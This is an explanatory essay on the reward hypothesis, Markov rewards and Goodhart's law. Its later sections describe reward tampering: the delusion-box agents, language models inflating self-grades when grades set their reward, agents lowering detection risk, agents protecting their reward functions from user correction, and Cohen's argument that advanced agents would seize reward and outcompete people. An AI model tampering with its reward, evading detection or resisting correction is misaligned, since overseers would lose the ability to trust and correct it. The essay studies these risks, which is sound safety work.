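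In one sense the reward hypothesis is trivially true. If a designer knows which action she wants in every situation, she can award 1 whenever the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise, and the behaviour she wants will earn the most. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, accept this but say the reward must also rank worse behaviours, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best one. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of a small grid with a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" picks out the best route, but leaves open whether standing still is better than walking into the fire.

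### Four conditions on preferences

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found the conditions under which numbers can represent preferences between gambles. For example, a woman might be choosing between raffle tickets that each give some chance of winning a bicycle, a radio and a mug. Their theorem requires her preferences to meet four conditions, called axioms.

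- Completeness: given any two tickets, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. She may be indifferent between a red bicycle and a blue one, but she may not be without any view.
- Transitivity: if she likes the bicycle at least as much as the radio, and the radio at least as much as the mug, she likes the bicycle at least as much as the mug.
- Independence: mixing the same thing into two options doesn't change which is better. If she prefers the bicycle to the radio, she also prefers "heads the bicycle, tails the mug" to "heads the radio, tails the mug".
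- Continuity: if the radio lies between the bicycle and the mug, there is some chance of the bicycle, with the mug otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as the radio for certain.

If her preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the ticket with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone whose preferences follow expected utility in this way meets the conditions.

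We can find her utilities by asking her about gambles. If we set the mug at 0 and the bicycle at 1, and she is indifferent between the radio and a 70 per cent chance of the bicycle with the mug otherwise, then the radio gets 0.7. We can now predict choices she has never made. A ticket with an even chance of the radio or the mug is worth 0.35, and one with a 40 per cent chance of the bicycle and the mug otherwise is worth 0.4, so she should take the second.

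Her preferences determine the numbers only once we choose a scale and a zero point. If we multiply the numbers by 100 and add 20, the mug gets 20, the radio 90 and the bicycle 120. The two tickets are now worth 55 and 60, and she makes the same choice. The radio had 70 per cent of the bicycle's utility on the old scale and has 75 per cent on the new one, so this percentage doesn't measure anything about her preferences. Her preferences do determine the radio's position between the other two items, which is 70 per cent of the way from the mug to the bicycle on both scales.

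She wants the bicycle in order to ride it, not to get utility in this sense, and she would be no better off if someone wrote 500 beside it in the table. The radio's 0.7 also reflects how she feels about taking chances, so it is not a measure of the pleasure she would take in the radio. The theorem therefore supports the representation claim for people whose preferences meet the conditions, but it gives no support to the claim that bicycles and radios contain different amounts of one good thing.

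*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) applies the same point to reinforcement learning. It compares rewards to the words of a language and preferences to what the words mean. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they produce the same ranking.

### From whole histories to single steps

A raffle has one outcome, but an agent acts many times. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, therefore consider preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. If these preferences meet the four conditions, every history h has a utility u(h). One can then define the reward for taking a further step t as the utility it adds:

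r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h followed by t. When we add up these rewards the intermediate utilities cancel, and the total is the utility of the whole history, counting the empty history as 0. So the four original conditions are already enough to turn a goal into a sum of rewards.

Such a reward can be hard to calculate because it can depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose someone values her total winnings by their square root, so that each further pound matters less. Winning £36 is worth √36 = 6 to her if she has nothing, but only √136 − √100 ≈ 1.66 if she already has £100. An agent pursuing this goal for her would need to remember only her total winnings. But other goals may depend on the order and detail of every step. With ten possible combinations of observation and action per step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ histories of a hundred steps, and a goal might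 give each of them a different utility. The formula would still define the reward, but no computer could store the table of utilities needed to calculate it.

Designers therefore usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if preferences meet a fifth condition as well. In words, placing the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, and this factor depends only on that step. (Gambles give "strength" its meaning here, as they did when they located the radio between the mug and the bicycle.) Utilities then follow the rule

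u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is a history that begins with step t and continues with h.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 2 for watering the plants and 6 for sweeping the floor, and γ is 0.9 for both steps. Sweeping with nothing after it is worth 6, so watering and then sweeping is worth 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4. If the robot instead idles after watering, for a reward of 1, the history is worth 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. Sweeping alone is worth 5 more than idling alone. Putting watering before each reduces the difference to 4.5, which is 0.9 times 5, as the fifth condition requires.

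If γ is the same for every step, the rule gives the ordinary discounted sum. But γ can also vary between steps. If watering the plants would short-circuit the robot, γ is 0 for that step, and later steps add nothing. The rewards can all be multiplied by the same positive number, but unlike the utilities of raffle prizes, they can't all be shifted by the same amount. Adding 1 to every reward would favour longer histories over shorter ones, just as moving Bentham's zero favoured longer evenings.

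The theorem can apply to an agent's observations or to its designer's. A cleaning robot's goal might be a ranking of what its camera records, which Bowling and colleagues call a subjective goal. Usually the goal is the designer's, which they call an objective goal. The designer may observe more than the robot does, so the reward she sends it can depend on dirt the camera misses, such as dirt under the sofas. However, an agent that receives its reward from outside may have reason to interfere with that reward.

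Even an objective goal concerns only what the designer observes, whereas Parfit's exiled father wanted his children's lives to go well whether or not he ever heard about them. We can remove this limit by defining a history to include everything that happens, observed or not. The theorem still holds and a suitable reward function exists, but nobody is able to calculate the reward.

### When a condition fails

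People often break these conditions in practice. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is separate from which goals they can state. So the important cases are goals that break the conditions and that someone might endorse on reflection.

A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they are transitive. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the function would have to give A a number higher than A's own number. The preferences must also be complete, so no utility function can represent how a person compares two careers that are incomparable, or on a par, as Chang believes.

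Independence can fail when a goal includes a limit on an average. Bowling and colleagues show this with an example, adapted here to a delivery van. A fast trip earns 1 and has a safety margin of −1, while a slow trip earns 0 and has a margin of +1. The owner wants the highest expected earnings that keep the expected margin at or above zero.

| Plan | Expected earnings | Expected margin | Allowed? |
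|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between fast and slow | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Always fast | 1 | −1 | No |
| Coin-toss plan, with an even chance of a slow trip instead | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Always-fast plan, with an even chance of a slow trip instead | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The owner prefers the coin toss to always driving fast. But when the same chance of a slow trip is mixed into both plans, she prefers the mixture that contains "always fast". This reversal means that no utility function can represent her preferences, even one whose input includes every past trip.

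Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals of this type can fall outside their definition of a goal. An engineer who works to an average emissions limit might answer that the definition is too narrow. The disagreement partly depends on what counts as an outcome. If the owner cares about the van's total margin over a year, we can treat the whole year as one history and give a very low utility to any year that ends below zero, and independence then holds. But this is a different goal, because the original limit applied to the expected margin and would permit some years below zero.

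### Absolute priority

Giving one good absolute priority over another violates continuity. If both goods vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers can rank every combination of them correctly, even if we ignore gambles. The economist Gérard Debreu is usually credited with proving this in 1954.

Let friendship and pleasure each range from 0 to 1, and let any gain in friendship outweigh any loss of pleasure. Suppose a function u gives every combination a real number, with higher numbers for better lives. At a friendship level of 0.5, the life with full pleasure is better than the one with none, so u gives it a higher number. There is a fraction between any two different real numbers, so we can pick one between these two.

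We can do the same at a friendship level of 0.501. The worst life at this level is better than the best life at 0.5, so the new gap lies entirely above the old one and we have to pick a different fraction. Every level of friendship between 0 and 1 therefore gets its own fraction. But we can arrange all the fractions in an endless list, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that this is impossible for all the points on a continuous scale. There are more levels than fractions, so u cannot exist.

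With gambles, the problem arises even if there are only three outcomes, because probabilities vary continuously. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe outcome. For example, the bad outcome could be a fatal accident, and the safe outcomes winning £10 and winning nothing. A gamble between £10 and the accident is then worse than winning nothing, unless the chance of an accident is zero, in which case it is better. Continuity requires some probability at which the gamble and winning nothing are equally good, but there is no such probability.

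Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences which meet the other three conditions can still be represented, but by a list of numbers. To compare two options, one looks at the first numbers, and at the second only if the first are equal. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to agents that act over time. The rule for adding up rewards is the same, except that each reward is a list of numbers. In their two-number version, the first number depends on the probability of staying safe and the second on ordinary reward. They give the example of an agent with four steps to take on a small map. From one square it gives up a high reward because the other direction is safer, while from another, where both directions are equally dangerous, it goes for the reward.

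Under the usual assumptions, these agents have a single policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that is best from every starting point and requires no randomness. Agents with limits on averages lack this guarantee.

Such an agent may not be desirable, because the smallest reduction in risk would outweigh everything else, as with any absolute priority. Two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the second objective would seldom count. Most people don't give absolute priority even to avoiding death, since they will cross a road to save £5. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that their approach suits only objectives that nobody is willing to trade off, and that a single reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. For example, if the available plans differ in accident risk by at least 0.001 or not at all, and in expected earnings by at most £10, a charge of £10,001 per accident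 always puts safety first. But the designer has to know these limits in advance.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Other goals meet the four original conditions but not the fifth. Abel and colleagues describe an agent that can take either of two actions in each of two states and must take a different action in each. For example, a robot at roadworks could shuttle between the west and east ends of a single lane, setting the signal at each end to red or green. Exactly one signal should be green.

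A Markov reward gives one number for each combination of end and colour, so there are four numbers. The acceptable policies are west-green with east-red and west-red with east-green. The unacceptable ones are green at both ends and red at both ends. Each pair of policies uses each of the four numbers once, so the two pairs have the same combined score. If each acceptable policy scores 10, the scores of the unacceptable ones add up to 20, so at least one of them scores 10 or more. Discounting makes no difference, because it shrinks the numbers for the second end equally in all four policies.

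The reward fails because it must score the east signal without regard to the west one. If the robot's observation at each end includes the colour of the other signal, the designer can reward the robot when the colours differ. Another of Abel and colleagues' examples, "always move in the same direction" on a grid, has the same problem when the agent observes only its position.

Such failures also occur outside specially constructed cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function, and fewer sets had one when the acceptable policies differed more. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a reward function for a given environment if one exists and reports when none does.

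Skalse and Abate give a task that looks just as simple: "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent must remain able to return, but it doesn't have to do so. Suppose two houses have identical rooms, but in one of them the cellar door locks behind anyone who goes in. A robot given this task should stay out of that cellar but may enter the other. A reward function that depends only on whether the robot enters the cellar has to give the same number in both houses.

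For either house alone, a designer could list the places the robot can't return from and penalise it for entering them. Skalse and Abate prove that this is always possible in a known environment, and that no single reward function can do it in every environment. But the designer has to know the house already to make the list, and reinforcement learning is usually meant to let the agent learn about its environment for itself.

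Whether a reward can represent attitudes to risk is more disputed. Silver and colleagues write that a single reward can represent risk-averse goals, but Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot express the standard forms of aversion to risk in an agent's total reward, at least when γ is 0.5 or more, as it nearly always is. The woman who values her winnings by their square root shows how both can be right, because her choice between a certain £36 and a coin toss for £100 depends on what she already has. If she has nothing, the £36 is worth 6 to her and the toss is worth 5 on average, so she takes the £36. If she already has £100, taking the £36 gives her a total value of √136, about 11.66, and the toss gives an average of about 12.07, so she tosses the coin.

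A reward that depends only on the current offer would favour the same choice both times. One that also depends on her running total can favour the right choice each time, and Silver and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the whole history. Abel and Ho report recent work on agents that keep such a total. Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues showed in 2025 that these agents can pursue goals like keeping a total within a given range.

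*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier workshop version of Skalse and Abate's paper, presented its results as a disproof of Sutton's hypothesis. The risk and return tasks do not disprove it, because Sutton did not say that the reward must depend only on the latest step. The van with its average limit and the agent with absolute priorities are stronger counterexamples, since extra memory would not help with either. A defender of Sutton must either deny that these are proper goals or replace them with similar ones that meet the conditions.

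Some recent critics question the theorem's assumption about what a goal is. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that Bowling and colleagues have settled the hypothesis on its own terms, but argues that open-ended evolution is a different type of goal-directed process. A bacterium regulates its temperature and acidity within its lifetime, while selection operates across generations. This objection challenges the use of the theorem as a theory of all purposes, but doesn't affect the proof.

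### Rewards with several numbers

In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) disagree with Silver and colleagues and argue that agents should receive a vector, a list with a separate number for each objective. They point out that animals and people pursue several objectives at once, and they think separate numbers would make powerful systems safer. A related forum post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, considers an agent with a primary objective, such as collecting rocks, and further objectives meant to keep its behaviour acceptable. If these are combined into a single total, enough rocks can make up for almost any harm, but a designer can forbid that exchange if the numbers are kept separate.

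The usual reply is that the agent still has to choose. Suppose a robot taxi has three routes, which score (9, 3), (5, 8) and (4, 2) for safety and speed. The third is worse than the others on both counts, so the taxi can rule it out. But the scores alone don't determine whether (9, 3) is better than (5, 8). Skalse and Abate note that an agent with several rewards needs a further rule for trading them off.

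If the rule is a weighted sum, the vector adds nothing, because a single reward with the same weights gives the same ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that weighted sums are the only rules whose ranking a single Markov reward can reproduce. Under a rule that ranks policies by their lowest expected score, for example, policies with expected scores of (10, 0) and (0, 10) tie at 0. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives expected scores of (5, 5), so the coin toss ranks higher, with a lowest score of 5. This violates independence, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is no better than either. Yet a father with two children and one concert ticket might reasonably think it better to toss a coin than to simply give the ticket to either child.

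So the reply is correct that every choice needs a ranking, or at least a rule for deciding without one, but the ranking need not come from one number. An agent that puts safety first and uses speed to break ties can compare any two policies, although no single utility function represents its preferences.

Separate numbers are also useful to an owner who accepts a weighted sum but is unsure of the weights. New weights can reverse a ranking, as they did for the surgeon and the teacher. An owner who has kept both scores for each taxi route can recalculate when she changes her mind. If she has kept only an unweighted total of 12 for the first route, she can't tell whether it was safe and slow or fast and dangerous.

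## Why maximising a received signal gives a reason to tamper with it

Even if a designer finds a number that expresses her goal exactly, she has to get it to the agent through sensors, programs or wiring, and the agent may be able to interfere with any of these. If the agent maximises the number it receives, it has a reason to interfere whenever doing so would produce a higher number than doing the intended task.

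### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem with an imaginary "delusion box" that all of an agent's observations pass through before reaching it. At each step the agent acts in the world and also writes a program for the box, which can replace any observation with another. At the start, the box changes nothing. It represents the control that a real agent is likely to have over its immediate surroundings, such as a robot's ability to hang a picture in front of its own camera.

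They compared four agents that learn and plan as well as is theoretically possible and differ mainly in what they maximise. The first maximises reward, a number from 0 to 1 that arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, and it doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose working would earn it 0.5 per step if there is a box and, to make the case for working stronger, the full 1 if there isn't. Suppose also that trying to use a missing box would earn nothing. If the probability of a box is p, the expected reward per step is p for using it and 0.5p + (1 − p) for working, so the agent uses the box once p is above two-thirds.

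The second agent has a goal that it can reach only once, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose its goal is to fetch a parcel, which takes ten steps, but three faked observations would make it look as though the parcel had arrived. Fetching the parcel is worth 1/2¹⁰, while faking its arrival is worth 1/2³, or 128 times as much. The agent will therefore use the box if it thinks the chance that the box exists is greater than 1 in 128. This agent receives no reward signal, but the problem still arises because its observations determine whether it has reached its goal.

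The third agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Because the world is hard to predict, the agent programs the box to show something predictable.

The fourth agent seeks knowledge by trying to rule out as many as possible of the worlds it might be in. It cannot learn what lies behind the box from observations it wrote itself. It might try the box to find out how it works, but Ring and Orseau argue that it will not keep using it. The other three agents use the box instead of dealing with the world behind it, because observations they make themselves can supply everything they maximise.

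Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world. The drawback is that it has no other goal, so nobody can assign it a task. For example, a knowledge-seeking robot might learn a great deal about the dirt in a house without removing any of it.

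Ring and Orseau argue that if the world can alter the reward-maximising agent's program, the agent still has a reason to protect that program once the box shows a constant 1. In their simplest case, the program either stays as it is or turns into a "simpleton" that sets every reward to 0. The agent receives 1 for as long as its program survives, so it maximises reward by surviving. It can also falsify the reward alone and leave the rest of its observations accurate, which lets it see threats coming. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, and so lose information that might protect them.

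### A proof that tampering pays more

Many of Ring and Orseau's arguments are informal. Africa and Ting prove a narrower result from four assumptions:

- The reward at every step lies between 0 and 1.
- The agent can tamper in every state of the world.
- Tampering brings an expected reward of 1, whatever the state of the world.
- Honest actions, which affect the agent's observations only by changing the world, bring an expected reward of at most r, where r is below 1.

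An agent that tampers at every step receives a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), and no behaviour can earn more. Now suppose it takes one honest step first. That step earns at most r, and everything after it is worth at most γ/(1 − γ). Tampering straight away is therefore better by at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r.

The discount factor γ cancels, so the result holds however much weight the agent gives to the future. If r is 0.8, the agent loses at least 0.2 by taking a single honest step.

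| Discount factor γ | Always tampers | One honest step, then tampers | Always honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.8 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.8 | 80 |

The assumption that tampering is always possible excludes any punishment that takes the option away. Suppose each act of tampering carries a 5 per cent chance that the owner notices and switches the robot off for good, after which it earns nothing. If γ is 0.9, constant tampering is now worth about 6.9, less than the 8 from constant honest work. But this gives the robot a reason to avoid detection, because if it can reduce the risk to 2 per cent, tampering is worth about 8.5 and is again the better choice.

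The last assumption can fail too. The cleaning robot can earn its maximum of 4 points per step without tampering, so once the rooms are clean it gains nothing by covering the lens. An agent that can reach the maximum by doing its task therefore has no incentive to falsify the input, at least once the task is done. It still has an incentive to edit the program, because the maximum is part of the program.

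### Language models that grade themselves

The proof shows which behaviour is best for an agent with a given reward. Africa and Ting also tested what behaviour training actually produces, using two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models did three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Training ran for 500 rounds on 100 examples, and each round adjusted the model according to the reward it had just received.

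In the control condition, an external score for the answer set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward, so a model could get the maximum reward for a nonsense answer by giving itself a 1.

In the selfgrade condition, where Llama's grades of its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, where the grades did not set the reward, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. It was about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the control condition. Because both conditions used the same grading prompt, Africa and Ting attribute the difference of 0.37 to control over the reward. The remaining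 0.55 is overconfidence that occurs without that incentive.

Inflation in the selfgrade condition was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. In the honest condition, inflation was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear. Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right, so a model can learn to do both.

These results support the prediction that training will favour high grades if grades are the reward. They are weaker evidence of what the models were aiming at. In the selfgrade condition the reward did not depend on the summary, so training put little pressure on the model to improve it, and a model could drift towards high grades without representing the reward. Africa and Ting found that separating grades from rewards reduced the inflation, but they warn that a more capable model might inflate its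 grades anyway if it knew that people used them to decide whether to deploy it.

### Treating reward as evidence

One response is for the agent to use rewards as evidence about its designer's utility function. Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose this in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* and call it value reinforcement learning.

This is not enough by itself, as they show with a chess-playing agent. The agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its designer wants it to win, in which case a loss is worth −1, and a one-third chance that she wants it to lose, in which case a loss is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can also set its sensor to always report a reward of 1.

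Suppose a game-playing agent uses its reward to learn whether winning or losing is good. If it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, it will become certain that losing is good, because only that view fits a reward of 1 after a lost game. By that standard, the lost game is worth 1, while staying in a neutral position is worth 0. The agent therefore prefers to lose and falsify the evidence. Everitt and Hutter prove that this problem is general, because an agent of this kind values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

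Their solution is to restrict its actions. The agent may take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe match its present beliefs about what the designer wants. According to those beliefs, a lost game should bring −1 with a probability of two-thirds and +1 with a probability of one-third. With the sensor fixed, a lost game would bring +1 for certain, so the rule forbids that action. Losing with a working sensor is allowed, but its expected value is

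(2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 1 = −1/3,

so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change how likely you think it is that there is milk, but deciding to look should not. Deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes breaks this rule.

With this rule, the designer doesn't have to list every way of tampering. It also worked in a small simulation with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward. An ordinary reward maximiser always went to a state where the sensor read 3, the maximum. Under most settings, an agent following the rule could choose only states where the sensor was undistorted.

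But the proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences as an open problem. The designer must also ensure that the agent's initial beliefs about utility functions agree with its predictions of reward whenever the sensor works. It is unclear how well the method would perform if they agreed only roughly. Everitt and Hutter also note that some utility functions directly favour falsified evidence. If one of the agent's candidates is "the best state is one where my sensor reads 1", and the agent comes to believe it, the agent will think the designer wants it to tamper with the sensor.

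### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues analyse another remedy, current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. An agent modified in this way predicts future states of the world and scores them with its current reward function, whereas a standard agent predicts the rewards it will receive.

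Suppose a cleaning robot modified in this way considers editing its program to award 1,000 points per step. It predicts that its camera would then show four dirty rooms, scores them with its current program, and gets 0.

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to find out which incentives such a change removes. Arrows in these diagrams run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that thing to the reward. For a standard robot, two of the chains are:

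- action → tomorrow's program → tomorrow's reward
- action → rooms and camera → tomorrow's image → tomorrow's reward.

If the robot scores tomorrow's image with today's program, the first chain is broken, because today's program exists before the robot acts and tomorrow's program no longer affects the score. A missing chain proves that there is no incentive, but an existing chain shows only that there may be one, since its effect can be too weak to matter or go the wrong way.

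However, there is also a longer chain:

- action → tomorrow's program → tomorrow's action → rooms → reward, as today's program scores it.

If someone changes the robot's program overnight, the robot will act differently tomorrow, and today's program may give those actions a low score. A robot that takes this into account has a reason to protect its program, even from its owner. A robot that plans as though today's program will control all its later actions has no reason to protect the program or to change it.

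Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a version of their diamond grid. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects these values. The agent can also change them itself by stepping on two special tiles.

| Agent | What happens to the reward function | What the agent collects |
|---|---|---|
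| Standard | The agent sets both values to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the present function and plans for later changes | The agent avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses the present function and ignores later changes | The user corrects it | Diamonds |

The second agent resists good changes as well as bad ones, like a person who judges a complacency pill by her present preferences. The third agent accepts corrections but does not plan for them, so it can waste effort. It may carry rocks to the goal area and then, after the user corrects it, carry them out again to make room for diamonds.

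One condition for the third agent's indifference is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people or other programs can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that learn the intended reward function from the user. Such an agent goes to a trustworthy user as soon as possible. Under similar conditions, its only reason to influence what the user tells it is to make the information more useful. This is usually desirable, though they point out that an agent might also get more information by forcefully interrogating the user.

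### Tampering with the input

Even if the robot is modified to score future outcomes with its present reward function, it still has a reason to cover the camera lens, because that function awards full points for a black image. The incentive is weaker if the robot also needs that camera to navigate. If it has a second camera for navigation, it loses nothing by covering the first.

In theory, a reward function with access to the agent's whole history can prevent this. In one version of the grid, the best way to collect the diamond is to step up once, step right once and then stop, so the function could give reward only for that sequence. But a designer who knows the right sequence of actions can simply program the agent to carry it out.

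A more practical suggestion is to score the agent's model of the world. A robot that has covered its camera still has good evidence that the rooms are dirty, so a function that scores its beliefs about the rooms doesn't reward it for covering the camera. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed such utility functions in 2012. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he compares them to his reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and relationships, which he cares about now.

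The method requires an accurate model of the world. Hibbard replies that an agent without one will have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, he says, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He is right, but he underestimates the danger for a maximiser. Ordinary mistakes happen by chance, but an agent that searches for the highest score may find exactly the situations in which its model wrongly represents the rooms as clean.

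The designer must also be able to interpret the model. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent stores a belief as the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1), which might mean that the first of two states is 90 per cent likely. After further training, the agent might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function that still used the old encoding would then favour the opposite behaviour. If the function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent can also score highly by acquiring those beliefs.

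Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable, so they try to remove the agent's reason to tamper. They acknowledge that an agent with no such reason may still have a badly chosen reward function.

### The claim about advanced agents

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent which has to learn its goal from rewards cannot tell from any observation whether its designers were satisfied by the reward signal itself or by what the signal represents, such as clean rooms. It may conclude that the signal satisfied them.

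Suppose a robot has only ever received points while the camera was working properly. Its experience then fits two hypotheses equally well, that points follow clean rooms and that points follow clean images. It can test them by covering the lens for one step. The program awards points for images, so the test will support the second hypothesis.

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* concludes from six assumptions that a sufficiently advanced agent planning for the long term in an unknown environment would cause everyone to die. The first four are that the agent can form hypotheses at least as well as people can, understands when an experiment is worth running, has no strong initial bias against the message hypothesis, and can test that hypothesis using few resources. The fifth is that an agent with enough possible actions will probably have some way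 of taking control of its reward. The sixth is that an advanced agent will probably defeat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

The further ahead the agent plans, the stronger the bias needed to prevent the experiment. Suppose honest work earns the robot 0.8 per step. If points follow images, covering the lens earns 1 per step from now on, which is 0.2 more than honest work. If points follow rooms, the robot loses 0.8 once and then goes back to work. With γ at 0.9, the test is worthwhile only if the robot gives the image hypothesis a probability above about 29 per cent. With γ at 0.999, about 0.4 per cent is enough. A critic can therefore reject the third assumption only if training could produce a very strong bias, or if the agent does not plan far ahead.

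Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies and their main concerns about each. One is myopia, meaning that the agent cares only about the near future. Another is imitation learning, which trains the agent to copy people. A third is quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random from the better options in some set of ordinary actions instead of searching for the single best one. Imitation learning and quantilisation both avoid full maximisation, but this may also limit how far the agent can outperform the people or actions it draws on.

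A reason to tamper does not by itself imply human extinction. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that an advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. This resembles Ring and Orseau's result about survival. Once an agent receives the maximum reward, its only use for resources is to make that reward more secure. But open conflict with people might put the reward at risk. An agent that could tamper unnoticed might do better to stay unnoticed, unless it were very likely to win. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the agent would very likely win.

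A more basic objection is that trained systems may not aim at reward in the first place, which Cohen discusses in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Catastrophe could also happen without tampering. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable system tends to cause catastrophe if it pursues any fixed objective about outcomes, because human preferences are too complex to write down correctly. They accept that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless, and that designers could usually solve the problem by changing the objective.

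## What happens to a goal when its proxy is maximised

An agent can fail to do what its designer wanted without tampering with anything. A proxy that tracks the goal in ordinary cases may stop tracking it when a person or program searches hard for a high score.

The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Goodhart's law is best known in a simpler form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

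### A good proxy under strong selection

Suppose a language model writes several answers to a question, and a program picks the one that an automatic grader scores highest. For 999 answers in 1,000, the score is exactly the answer's quality, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The remaining 1 in 1,000 is nonsense with a quality of 0, but a bug in the grader gives it a score of 20. Across all answers, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.98.

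| Answers to choose from | Average score of the one picked | Average quality of the one picked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.3 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 19.9 | 0.1 |

With ten answers, the chance that at least one is nonsense is only 1 per cent, and picking the highest-scoring answer nearly doubles the quality. With 1,000 answers, the chance rises to 63 per cent, and the program always picks a nonsense answer if there is one. The correlation is so high because it mostly reflects typical answers, but the highest-scoring answer in a large batch is not typical.

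In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four types of Goodhart's law. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, requires only random error in the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. An answer that scores s points above average is then better than average by

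s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error have the same variance, an answer that scores 6 points above average is on average only 3 points better. Anyone who trusted the score will be disappointed, but a higher score still means a better answer.

The other types can make selection useless or harmful. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy worked, such as the nonsense answer. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because they share a cause. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent manipulates the proxy.

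Even purely random errors can be dangerous if some of them are very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, meaning how quickly larger gaps become rare. Height has a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average adult, while wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average.

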